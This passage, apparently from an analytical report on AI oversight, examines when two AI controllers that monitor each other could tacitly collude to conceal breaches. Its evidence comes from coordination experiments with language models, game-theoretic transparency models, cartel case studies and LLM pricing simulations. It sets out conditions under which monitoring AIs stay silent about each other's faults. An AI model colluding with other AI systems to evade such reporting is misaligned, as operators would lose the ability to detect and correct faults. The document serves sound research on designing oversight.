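Controllers inclined to collude may also have to settle on the same method. If A and B could hold back capacity in several ways but would gain only by choosing the same one, each would have to guess the other's choice. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that people often solve such problems by picking an option that stands out, now called a focal point. In one of his games, two people win a prize if they both name heads or both name tails, and they usually succeed by naming heads.

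Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how well language models do this. They gave 16 models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as "Name a city" or "Name a colour". Some respondents only had to give a valid answer, others had to match an unseen partner's answer, and the rest had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

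| Pair | Any valid answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies of a model agreed far more often than people did, even when agreeing didn't matter. They also changed their answers when they had to match a partner. Asked for any positive number, the models chose the number 1 about 6% of the time, but about 79% of the time when they had to match.

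Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found more mixed results with over 20 models. They reused multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the task was to match a partner, the models they analysed most closely did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Models from the same family matched more often. More reasoning did not help, and one model often reasoned at length and then picked the first option in a randomly ordered list.

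Neither experiment tested collusion, because no player in a matching game gains by deviating. A and B could use a focal point to choose the hours for holding back capacity, but it would not remove the incentive to report.

### Agents that follow the majority

Agents can also converge by watching what others choose, which requires some monitoring but no messages. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026 under a slightly longer title) studied this in groups of agents based on ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time then saw a list of everyone else's current choices and chose again. The prompt did not ask the agents to agree, and they gained nothing by agreeing.

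Most of the models followed the majority, and they did so in a regular way. Let m be the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is then roughly

½[tanh(βm) + 1],

a formula that physicists also use for magnets. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the others. At β = 0 it tosses a coin. At β = 2, if three quarters of the group hold the first option, it chooses that option about 88% of the time.

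A group reaches full agreement quickly only if β is above about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. The estimated limit is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still coordinated at 1,000, the largest group tested. More capable models generally had higher limits, and all of these models are now old.

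Researchers disagree about the cause of the limits. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes them to how models read long lists and turn them into counts, whereas De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks. If the first explanation is right, giving agents a tally instead of a list might let much larger groups agree.

"Majority-following is a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself," De Marzo told Dolan (2026) in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. He added that the result does not show whether agents reason about others' intentions. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, likewise points out that the findings do not show that the agents intended to cooperate. The agents had no payoffs, so they had nothing to gain by colluding.

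Conformity could still matter to the people served by a large group of controllers. If most controllers in a fleet visibly let breaches pass, the rest might do the same without working out whether it benefited them. They might equally conform to a habit of reporting breaches. In a follow-up preprint, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents choosing between opposing positions on topics such as environmental policy. According to Dolan, the groups often settled for long periods on a position that went against the agents' individual leanings, because the early choices happened to favor it.

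### Correlation without a message

Closing the channels between controllers would not remove their resemblance, because the common cause that Hammond and colleagues describe would remain. Similarly, two people who have never met may both carry umbrellas because they heard the same forecast.

For two copies of a model, the common cause is their training, which ended before the operators installed either of them. Even if the operators cut the data link between A and B, delete the logs and keep each controller's code from the other, each can still use itself as a good model of its partner. Superrational silence then requires only that each believes the other is similar.

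The operators could withhold that fact too, but experiments suggest that this might not be enough. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable. Ballestero and colleagues found that telling a model it faced an identical copy, or "another person", made little difference on average to how often the answers agreed.

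Correlation is necessary for agents to work together but, as Hammond and colleagues say, not sufficient. Two copies of a model that reliably reports breaches will both report them, so their resemblance does the operators no harm. But if training has gone wrong in one copy, it has gone wrong in the other too, and the controller meant to catch the fault has the same fault.

### Whether varied models would weaken the effect

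To make prediction harder, designers could build A and B on different models. Ballestero and colleagues' figures suggest that this would make the controllers more independent, but not as independent as two people. When rewarded for matching, two different models agreed 53% of the time, compared with 72% for copies of one model and 31% for people. Using different models therefore closed a little under half of the gap between copies and people, and the result was much the same when the models had no reason to match.

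Different models may also rate each other as similar. Kundu and colleagues compared five models from four companies on tests of knowledge, moral judgement, personality and decision theory. The similarity scores ranged from 62% to 99%, except on a very hard exam. When a model read another's answers and explanations and rated the similarity, its score was high even for the exam.

The researchers then told the models their scores and had them play each other. When the scores were based on agreement in the moral or personality test, the models mostly cooperated and gained about 72% of what full cooperation would have added to the payoffs. They almost always defected when the scores were based on agreement in the exam.

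These scores measure agreement on test questions, which could be high even if one model's choice in the dilemma were no evidence of the other's. But collusion may be able to begin as long as each controller believes the two are alike. If A and B both act on that belief, both stay silent, whether or not it is true. If it is false, the collusion would be fragile, because a controller that realized this could report its partner and earn 3.

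Using varied models should therefore lower the real correlation between controllers, though it may have less effect on what they believe about each other. Nobody has measured whether it would bring responsiveness below one third in a choice like A and B's. The benefit would also shrink if all very capable systems come to reason alike whatever their origins, as some expect.

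## How much controllers must know about each other before collusion pays

Two controllers will usually know something about each other but will rarely have each other's complete code. Critch and colleagues cite work arguing that such partial knowledge is also more typical than either extreme in dealings between human institutions. Operators need to know how much of this knowledge collusion requires before they can decide what to withhold.

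### A chance of being noticed

The simplest models give each player some chance of noticing that its partner has changed plans. Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, call players translucent if such a change may show before they act, as a poker player's face can give away a bluff.

Suppose A intends to stay silent but is considering a report. It believes that B would notice the change with probability d and would then report too. If B noticed nothing, it would stay silent with probability s. By reporting, A saves the 1 that silence costs it, but lowers the chance of B's silence from s to (1 - d)s. That is a drop of ds, which costs A 3ds. Silence is therefore at least as good as reporting when

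ds ≥ 1/3.

This is the one-third test again, with ds as the responsiveness. If A is sure that B will stay silent unless it notices something, a one-in-three chance of B noticing is enough for collusion to be worthwhile. If A thinks B is only 60% likely to stay silent when it notices nothing, the chance of B noticing has to be about 56%.

Capraro and Halpern argue that people often cooperate in anonymous experiments because they bring beliefs from everyday life, where others can detect their intentions. The calculation uses only A's beliefs, so whether B can actually detect A's intentions makes no difference. Operators who hid each controller's code would also have to convince the controllers that it was hidden, since a controller that wrongly thought its partner could read its code might still stay silent.

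Real signals also produce false alarms. Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, study players who each choose a code of conduct and then get a noisy signal of whether the other player chose the same one. Let q be the probability that the signal shows a mismatch when the codes differ, and p the probability that it shows one when they are the same. Suppose the code is to stay silent unless the signal shows a mismatch. If A and B both follow it, each stays silent with probability 1 - p and earns 2(1 - p) on average. If A always reports instead, B stays silent with probability 1 - q and A earns 3(1 - q). Following the code is at least as good when

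q ≥ 1/3 + 2p/3.

If the signal never gives a false alarm, it has to detect one mismatch in three. If it gives a false alarm 10% of the time, it has to detect 40% of mismatches. In Block and Levine's own payoffs, cooperation is worth 5 to the partner instead of 3, which lowers the requirement without false alarms to one mismatch in five.

Repetition lowers the requirement much further. Suppose A and B play a known number of rounds, T, and there are no false alarms. Their code is to report from the start if the signal shows a mismatch, and otherwise to stay silent until the partner reports and then report every time. A's best way to cheat is to stay silent until the last round and report then. If B's signal missed the mismatch, A gains 1. If the signal caught it, B reports from the first round, and A ends up with -1 instead of 2T. For two or more rounds, Block and Levine's method then gives

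q ≥ 1/(2T + 2).

Over ten rounds, a 4.5% chance of detection is enough for collusion to pay, and over a hundred rounds, about 0.5% is enough. Controllers that run power plants would make such choices far more than a hundred times. The result also requires that each controller can see whether the other has reported. If controllers can watch each other for long periods, operators would have to hide the decision procedures almost perfectly to prevent collusion.

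In a larger group, not every controller needs information about the others. In *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, Block and Levine consider groups in which only some members get informative signals. If the members can send public messages, the informed ones truthfully share what they know in equilibrium, and a folk theorem holds.

### A designer who chooses what each program learns

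In these models, the quality of the signal is given. Duclaux and colleagues instead consider a designer who controls it, which is closer to the position of A and B's operators.

In their model, each side submits one program to play on its behalf, chosen from a finite list that both sides know. The designer has chosen a "transparency map", which assigns to every program the belief that its opponent will receive about it. A belief is a set of probabilities, one for each program on the list. Under full transparency, the belief gives probability 1 to the program that the other side submitted. If the map produces the same belief whatever the other side submits, the programs learn nothing about each other.

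To act on its belief, a program works out, for each program it believes it might be facing, whether it would cooperate if it were certain of facing that one. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches its caution level, a fixed number between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose B's program is DUPOC, which stays silent only if it can prove that its partner will. It assigns a 60% probability to A being another DUPOC, 15% to A being a program that always stays silent and 25% to A being one that always reports. DUPOC would stay silent with either of the first two, which have a combined probability of 75%, so it stays silent if its caution level is 0.7 and reports if it is 0.8. At 0.7, B gets -1 if A turns out to be the program that always reports. If DUPOC had A's full code, it could never lose this way.

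The transparency level measures how much a map reveals. Suppose the other side's program is equally likely to be any of the N on the list. Information theory puts the uncertainty about which one it is at log₂N bits, or 3 bits for eight programs. The transparency level is the share of this uncertainty that a signal from the map removes on average:

t = 1 - (uncertainty that remains)/log₂N.

A signal that narrowed eight equally likely programs down to two equally likely ones would leave 1 of the original 3 bits of uncertainty, so t would be two thirds. At t = 0 the signal reveals nothing about the other program, and at t = 1 it identifies the program exactly.

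Choosing such a map is a problem in information design, a branch of economics. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) describe a designer who influences players only by committing in advance to a rule for what they will learn. The players are uncertain about some fact that affects their payoffs. Duclaux and colleagues replace this fact with the other side's program. Because the other side chooses its program, the designer's rule also affects which programs are worth submitting.

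Bergemann and Morris find that a designer has less influence over players who already know a lot. Operators who install two copies of one model have this problem, because each copy starts with good information about how the other works.

The choice of a map also depends on which equilibrium the designer expects. Most of Bergemann and Morris's survey assumes that the designer can pick the equilibrium. A and B's operators would then have no reason to fear transparency, because two programs that always report are in equilibrium under every map. But the survey also describes a cautious version of the problem, in which the players settle on the equilibrium worst for the designer. That version suits operators who worry about collusion, and it would require them to find a map that allows no collusive equilibrium.

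### Information that cannot support collusion

Duclaux and colleagues' theorem about unseen changes of action shows that some maps meet this standard, at least when each side commits to a single program. The theorem applies when both sides have "undetectable deviations", meaning that whatever program a side has submitted and whatever belief that program receives, the side could get any action it liked by switching to another program that its opponent cannot tell apart from the original. Only the original game's equilibria in fixed actions are then stable, so mutual silence is not.

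To see why, suppose A and B have submitted programs that both stay silent. By assumption, the list contains another program that B can't distinguish from A's, and that would report on the belief A's program now receives. If A switches to it, B's program receives the same belief as before and still stays silent. A now gets 3 instead of 2, so the original pair was not stable. By the same argument, in any game, each side's action in a stable pair must be its best reply to the other's, since otherwise that side could switch to a better action unnoticed. Conversely, the original game's equilibria in fixed actions remain equilibria here, as they do under full transparency.

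The condition concerns what a signal reveals about behaviour, and a signal can reveal a lot about which program a controller runs without revealing how it will act. Suppose the list of eight programs consists of four pairs, and the programs in each pair always do the opposite of each other. A signal that identifies the pair but not the program removes two thirds of the uncertainty about which program is running, but it supports no collusion because either side can swap its program for the opposite one without being noticed.

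Suppose instead that the signal shows only whether the partner is running one particular program, and that this program stays silent if the partner is running it too and reports otherwise. The signal removes only about 18% of the uncertainty, but two copies of the program can collude in equilibrium, because if either controller switched to another program, its partner would detect the switch and report. Operators therefore can't judge the danger from the amount of information that controllers share.

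Duclaux and colleagues compare their theorem to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1979 principle that an extra signal can improve an employment contract only if it adds information about what the employee did. On this account, it would be fairly harmless for A and B to know each other's training date, developer and list of plants, as long as controllers with the same details could still act differently. Test results would help the controllers collude only if they could not tell the tests from the real reporting choice. Tools that reveal what a network's internal computations do would be more dangerous for the controllers to have. Duclaux and colleagues expect such tools to help find the features of a model that other agents could use to predict it.

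The theorem describes what is stable when each side looks for a better program and can adopt it. Both assumptions matter for real controllers. Controllers whose training had made them always stay silent would keep colluding, whatever they knew about each other, until further training or their own reasoning led them to report.

The proof also assumes that B's program stays fixed while A switches. A controller that reasons from its similarity to other controllers would reject this assumption, because it would expect a copy of itself to make the same switch. It would then stay silent even though its own deviation is undetectable. Hiding decision procedures could therefore prevent collusion that depends on reading them without preventing superrational collusion.

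### An experiment with eight programs

Most real signals would fall between the extremes. To study them, Duclaux and colleagues took the eight programs from their full-transparency experiment, with the same payoffs, and computed the equilibria at transparency levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Four of the programs are DUPOC, CUPOD and the two that always take the same action. The other four work out how the partner would treat some simple program. One, for example, stays silent only if its partner would stay silent with the program that always stays silent.

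The researchers built the beliefs from a measure of how different two programs are. A belief gives most weight to the partner's actual program, and the weight it gives any other program shrinks exponentially with that program's difference from the actual one. Making the weights shrink faster raises the transparency level.

The difference between two programs was measured in two ways. The behavioural measure counts how many of the eight programs would get a different action from one than from the other. The syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger one. The table gives the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

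| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a caution level of 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual reporting. At 0.48, an equilibrium appears in which both sides always stay silent. In simulations where more successful programs spread, every population at 0.48 and above ended in full cooperation, even though mutual reporting was still an equilibrium. At a caution level of 1, any doubt about the partner prevents cooperation, so full cooperation requires full transparency.

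Much of this sharpness comes from how the model is built. A program always receives the same belief about a given partner, and its action changes all at once when the total crosses its caution level. If A switches from a silent program to one that reports, B's action either always changes or never does, so responsiveness is either 1 or 0. In Block and Levine's model the signals are random, so responsiveness can also take any value in between. All eight programs also share one caution level in each run. When Duclaux and colleagues averaged the results over the six caution levels in the table, cooperation rose in steps instead of a single jump. A mixed group of real controllers would probably not have one clear threshold either.

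The two columns also show that, as expected from the theorem, the transparency level alone doesn't determine whether collusion is possible. At a transparency level of 0.5 and a caution level of 0.8, only behavioural signals allow full cooperation. At a transparency level of 0.1 and a caution level of 0.5, only syntactic signals do.

But the theorem can't explain why the programs report below the thresholds. It applies only if every program produces the same belief as at least one other program. In the experiment, each of the eight produces a different belief whenever transparency is above zero. This follows from the definitions, though Duclaux and colleagues do not discuss it. At a transparency level of 0.01, the belief is nearly even across the list but still gives the true program slightly more weight than any other. The level is low because it measures what a single random draw from the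 belief would reveal, but the program receives the whole belief.

A partner that understood the map could therefore work out exactly which program it was facing, even at 0.01. The eight programs instead take the probabilities at face value and compare the total with their caution level, which keeps them from cooperating. A more sophisticated controller given the same beliefs might be able to collude far below the levels in the table, so the thresholds are better read as describing how these programs use information than as limits on what the information makes possible.

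### Whether less information always means less collusion

In the experiment, more transparency generally allows more cooperation, but there are exceptions. With behavioural signals at a caution level of 0.8, equilibria with some cooperation also exist at transparency levels from 0.13 to 0.15. In this range the simulated populations never settle but cycle among four of the programs, and both sides stay silent about 20% of the time. At a transparency level of 0.3, every population ends in mutual reporting, so an operator who reduced transparency from 0.3 to 0.14 would in this case get more collusion. Similar ranges exist at caution levels of 0.7 and 0.9.

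Duclaux and colleagues have no general proof that more transparency leads to more cooperation. They point out that extra information may help a program detect a deviation, but it also changes the program's input and so may change its action.

The results also depend on an open question in logic, because two of the pairings, both involving DUPOC, turn out differently depending on how long a proof must be to show that DUPOC's search fails when its partner always reports. The figures above assume that this proof is too long for DUPOC to find. If DUPOC can find it, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in separate ranges of low transparency, with gaps between them and the upper range. Duclaux and colleagues therefore don't claim a single threshold in that case.

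None of the figures can be applied directly to real controllers. They come from short programs playing one game once, and the researchers tested partial transparency only with this one list of eight. The transparency level is defined relative to such a list. Nobody has a list of the decision procedures a language-model controller might use, or knows how likely each one is, so a level of 0.48 has no clear meaning for A and B. The researchers acknowledge that much work remains to extend their results from toy programs to large neural networks.

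Adding noise to a signal may also prevent less collusion than operators would hope. In the threshold example from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, the random error was between 0 and 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that full cooperation remains an equilibrium however wide this range is, as long as every error within it is equally likely. If the range becomes ten times as wide, the programs can make their thresholds ten times as high, and a program that deviates still loses as much of the other's cooperation as before.

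The shape of the noise can matter more than its size. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a bell-shaped error in a version of the game where a partner's silence is worth 2 instead of 3. In equilibrium, both programs then set the same threshold, never above the most likely error, so each stays silent at most half the time. With the same payoffs but equally likely errors, they could stay silent all the time. If the signal never varies, the equilibria are those of the original game. Operators who want to blur what controllers know about each other would therefore have to consider how the controllers might adapt.

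## Information about past actions, in cartels and among AI agents

Two controllers that know nothing about each other's decision procedures can still collude if they interact repeatedly and can see each other's past actions. Each can then decide whether to stay silent based on what its partner has done. Cartels face the same problem of getting members to keep to an agreement, so there is evidence from real markets as well as from theory.

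### How punishment sustains silence

Suppose A and B play the reporting game once a day, with no known last day. Each stays silent until its partner reports it, then reports every day from then on. Economists call this rule a grim trigger. While both stay silent, each earns 2 a day. If A reports B, A earns 3 that day, but B reports A every day afterward, and A can then earn at most 0 a day.

Whether the extra 1 is worth it depends on how much A cares about later days. The discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 tomorrow is worth to a controller today. With δ = 0.9, tomorrow's payoff counts for 90% of today's, and the next day's for 81%. The discount factor can also reflect the risk that the dealings will end. A controller that values all days equally, but expects a 10% chance each day that the operators will replace it, also has a δ of 0.9.

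Permanent silence is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + ..., which adds up to 2/(1 - δ). Now suppose that B's punishment starts k rounds after A's first report, because B takes that long to find out. A earns 3 in each of the first k rounds and 0 afterwards, which is worth 3(1 - δᵏ)/(1 - δ). Silence is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3(1 - δᵏ), that is, when

δᵏ ≥ 1/3.

This is the one-third test with δᵏ in place of responsiveness. By staying silent, A gives up 1 in every round but secures B's silence, which is worth 3 to A, in every round after the first k. Those later rounds carry a share δᵏ of the total value of all rounds.

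| Rounds before punishment starts (k) | Lowest discount factor at which collusion pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

Delay makes collusion harder, but no delay rules it out for a controller that is patient enough. The effect of a delay depends on how much value a payoff loses over the whole delay, not just on the number of rounds, because a controller that acts every hour discounts very little from one round to the next. If A discounts the future by 10% a year, a payoff keeps more than a third of its value for over ten years, so collusion would still be worthwhile if B found out about a report a decade late. If A instead expects a 50% chance each year that the operators will replace it, collusion is worthwhile only with delays of up to about 19 months. Nobody knows what discount factor a real controller would have.

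A known last round would be a more serious obstacle to collusion. Neither controller can punish a report made in the last round, so both report in it. Because both will report then anyway, a report in the second-to-last round brings no extra punishment, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The grim trigger can therefore sustain collusion only if the controllers don't know which round is last, and even then mutual reporting is also stable.

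### Noticing a betrayal

One party to an agreement can punish another for breaking it only if it notices the breach. The economist George Stigler treated this as the central problem of cartels in a 1964 article, because a member can secretly cut its prices. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that research since Stigler has stressed that colluding firms need to observe their rivals' actual prices and detect changes quickly. Otherwise, collusion tends to break down. Secret discounts are therefore widely considered a normal part of healthy competition among a few large firms.

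Detection may also be a matter of chance. In a model by Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a firm notices each betrayal with probability ρ and then punishes it forever. With the payoffs of the reporting game, their condition for collusion becomes

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2ρ).

If B notices every report, the required discount factor is one third, as before. It rises to 0.5 if B notices half of them and to 0.83 if B notices one in ten. In the last case, B takes ten rounds on average to notice that A is reporting every time. Collusion still requires less patience than with a fixed ten-round delay, where the required discount factor was 0.90, because B might notice any report immediately.

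Noise can also produce false alarms. If the operators suddenly penalize B, A may have reported it, or they may have inspected it themselves. In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled firms in this position, which see only the market price. The price may fall because a rival has secretly sold too much or because demand is weak. The firms start a price war whenever the price drops below a set level, and return to colluding after a fixed time, so price wars break out even when nobody has cheated. The firms cannot ignore low prices, because cheating would then go unpunished.

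False alarms make collusion less profitable even when it remains stable. Suppose A and B never miss a betrayal, but each round has a 10% chance of a false alarm, after which both report forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, colluding is then worth about 0.7 a round instead of 2. Temporary punishments, like those in Green and Porter's model, limit this loss.

### Published concrete prices in Denmark

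Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete posted list prices publicly but gave individual customers large confidential discounts. In October 1993, Denmark's Competition Council decided to collect actual invoice prices from 18 production sites in three regions and publish them by firm. The Council hoped building contractors would use the figures to find better deals, but the figures also gave the concrete makers much better information about one another's past prices.

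Prices rose instead. Albaek and colleagues report that the average price of the two grades the Council tracked rose 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose 1.9% in the first three quarters of the year. The Council published the January prices on 8 April and the April prices on 5 July. Four plants that together had nearly the whole market around Aarhus, Denmark, raised their prices for one grade by 20 to 25% between April and July. Their prices had differed from the average by up to 30%, but moved to within about 2 to 4% of it, and the largest discounts disappeared.

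An economic upturn seems unlikely to explain the increase. Danish concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994, but it was still below its 1991 level, and the industry had a lot of spare capacity. In 1987, when it produced over 50% more than in 1994, its plants ran at about 41% of capacity. Rising costs don't seem to explain the increase either, since wages and energy prices barely moved and cement became cheaper.

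The regional pattern also fits an explanation based on information. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the Council sampled only half of the production sites, and in Northern Jutland, where the sampled plants may have been local monopolies with few rivals to watch.

Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 or from regions where the Council did not publish, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence. The Council had some earlier data but refused them access. Still, higher demand doesn't easily explain why neighbouring firms' prices converged just after the figures came out. The Council stopped publishing in December 1996, after noting that list and actual prices had moved closer together only because actual prices had risen.

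The monitoring in this case was slow and patchy. Figures typically appeared three months late and covered only the first month of each quarter, so a discount given only in February would never have shown up. If the explanation is right, this monitoring was enough for firms that expected to face the same few rivals for years, as the delay calculation suggests.

The source of the figures mattered too. The industry's trade association did not collect sales prices from its members. Albaek and colleagues suggest that members' own reports might not have been credible, because a firm that gives secret discounts also has a reason to lie about them. The Council solved that problem for the firms by publishing invoice prices. Operators who gave A and B verified copies of each other's logs could solve the same problem for their controllers.

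### Competition rules on old and combined data

Competition authorities now often try to limit what rivals learn about each other. In August 2024, for example, the U.S. government sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that competing landlords were using the software to share sensitive data and align their prices. The two sides proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement requires no damages or admission of wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025), and there was no trial, so the settlement does not prove that the software raised rents.

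With narrow exceptions, the terms bar the software from using other landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data, but only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in effect.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains how the age limits fit the rental market. The most common lease lasts 12 months, and only about 7% are longer. Data that are at least 16 months old therefore include almost no active leases, and the settlement exempts such data from the check for active leases. The Department describes such limits as specific to the industry and the facts, so operators have no reason to copy the 12-month figure for a power network.

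Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage may not give its landlord customers their rivals' nonpublic data "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age", apart from some survey data collected before October 2024. This ban probably does more to stop firms from punishing each other than the age limit on training data. With the payoffs of the reporting game, a year's delay would not prevent punishment among firms that discount the future by 10% a year.

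The RealPage restrictions cover the rents and discounts that landlords agree on with tenants, unless these are public. Landlords can still see one another's advertised rents, and the software may use them. Danish concrete firms were in a similar position before 1994, when they could see each other's list prices but lacked information about discounts.

Combining firms' data hides each firm's figures less well when there are few firms. *Information exchange in cartels* notes that Japan's competition authority refused to let producers of titanium sponge exchange even industry totals, because there were only two producers. Each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's, just as B can work out A's output from the region's total.

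Some measures restrict information about plans or delay the detection of betrayals, instead of dealing with records. Idowu and colleagues describe a European case in which container shipping companies had to stop announcing non-binding future price increases, which could serve as signals to rivals. They also explain that competition specialists often recommend sealed bids because a cartel member can then undercut the others without being detected immediately. In an open auction, the other members would see the betrayal as it happened and could punish it immediately.

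### When a cartel prefers less information

Some cartels have deliberately withheld information from their own members. At meetings in Italy, makers of isostatic graphite, an industrial material, passed a calculator around the table and each firm secretly added its sales, so that everyone saw the total but not any other firm's figure. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) try to explain such behaviour, which makes little sense if more monitoring always helps collusion.

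They distinguish three effects of better information. It supports collusion by helping cartel members detect betrayals and adjust their joint plan to current conditions. But it also helps each member work out when and how to betray the others most profitably.

A variation on the reporting game shows how this last effect can dominate. Suppose B holds back a lot of capacity in half of all periods and little in the other half. A earns 4 from a lone report in the first kind of period and 2 in the second. If both controllers stay silent, each still earns 2 a day, and B always learns of a report the next day because the operators act on it.

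If A cannot tell the periods apart, a report earns it 3 on average, and the required discount factor is one third, as before. If A can read B's recent log, it can wait for a period when a report earns 4. Staying silent is then at least as good as reporting only if 2/(1 - δ) ≥ 4, so the required discount factor rises to one half. If the game is the same from B's side and both controllers have a discount factor of 0.4, they can collude only if they cannot read each other's logs.

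Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a general version for cartels in which each firm keeps to its home territory. Their main assumptions are that a firm always notices when a rival enters its territory, that it can set its own best price without knowing conditions elsewhere, and that all firms know each other's costs. Under these assumptions, more information about rivals' prices and sales doesn't help a firm detect betrayals or plan, but it helps the firm see where and when an invasion would be most profitable. Better information therefore never lowers the patience firms need for full collusion, and often raises it.

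The result also depends on who sees the information. If market conditions are known and all firms see the same signals and act only on them, extra detail cannot reduce the profits a cartel can sustain, because the firms could agree to ignore it. But if a firm sees its rival's figures privately, the cartel cannot stop it from using them to decide whether to break the agreement.

A cartel may do best with a moderate amount of information when information both helps and hurts it. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, better signals tell a firm more about conditions in its rival's territory, but also make the rival more likely to notice an invasion. Collusion requires the same patience with no information as with full information, and less patience at every level in between. A fully informed firm can pick the perfect moment to invade. When firms have no information, one can still invade on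 a guess, because its rival will notice only if it loses customers. Operators who reduced AI agents' monitoring of one another from full to partial could therefore make collusion easier.

In another example, the more patient the firms are, the more information is best for the cartel. Sugaya and Wolitzky also construct a case in which privacy helps the cartel even though market conditions never change, because the firms' agreement makes cheating more tempting at some times than at others. Their proof for this case covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149.

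The historical evidence is suggestive but limited. A European cartel in copper plumbing tubes at first circulated each producer's sales volumes. From January 1998, it exchanged only totals through a statistical bureau, even though its means of sharing data had improved. Of four cartels that chose to share less precise data, three also divided up territories or customers, compared with ten of 20 others. Sugaya and Wolitzky say that such differences are not statistically significant, and that firms may simply be more willing to report their sales if rivals cannot see the figures.

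*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a group of firms that rigged bids. When the group feared that a member might defect, it kept the planned winning bid secret from the firms that were supposed to lose. A firm that wanted to steal the contract didn't know how low to bid, so it risked betraying the group and still losing the contract.

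The Danish case and the graphite cartel are compatible, because betrayal was harder to detect without shared data in the Danish case. A concrete firm could hide a discount from its rivals, so the published prices gave them information they could not otherwise get. In the graphite cartel, a firm that invaded a rival's territory took customers whom the rival would notice losing.

A and B may be closer to the second case if the operators visibly act on every report. Each also runs its own plants and can hold back capacity without knowing the details of the other's operations. Hiding their logs from each other might then do nothing to prevent collusion, or even make it easier. If the operators act on reports discreetly, so that a controller can't tell who reported it, access to the logs would matter much more for punishing whoever did.

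A lack of data sharing is also poor evidence that firms are innocent. Wolitzky told MIT News that firms accused of price-fixing defend themselves by pointing out how little information they exchanged, although they may not need much to collude.

### Pricing experiments with AI agents

Researchers have tested some of these ideas by letting AI agents set prices in simulated markets. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that agents trained by Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how valuable each action is in each situation, learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported the same for language models in 2024. According to Keppo and colleagues, the agents in each market in these studies were usually identical or nearly so, which real competitors rarely are.

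Keppo and colleagues therefore varied the agents. Most of their agents used the 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model from 2025. In each round, the sellers set their prices at the same time, then saw their own sales and profits and, in most conditions, their rivals' prices for up to 100 past rounds. They had no access to the demand formula or the length of the game.

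The researchers told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted ones to use a discount factor of 0, so that only the current round counted. Each condition had ten runs. A run ended when the prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. With two sellers, the competitive price was about $1.47 and the most profitable joint price about $1.92.

| Sellers | Average rounds until the run ended | Average price | Above $1.47 |
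|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 195 | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | 159 | $1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 141 | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without the rival's prices | 151 | $1.58 | 7% |
| Patient model and fixed Q-learner | never settled | $1.51 | 2% |
| Patient model and adapting Q-learner | never settled | $1.58 | 8% |
| Patient models with 32 and 14 billion weights | 458 | $1.78 | 21% |
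| Three patient | 208 | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 542 | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | never settled | $1.51 | 3% |

The first two rows fit the theory, because patient pairs charged far more than short-sighted ones. The agents' written reasoning often mentioned avoiding a price war. But Keppo and colleagues measured prices and do not claim to know what kept them high, so the results are weak evidence that the agents were enforcing collusion through punishment.

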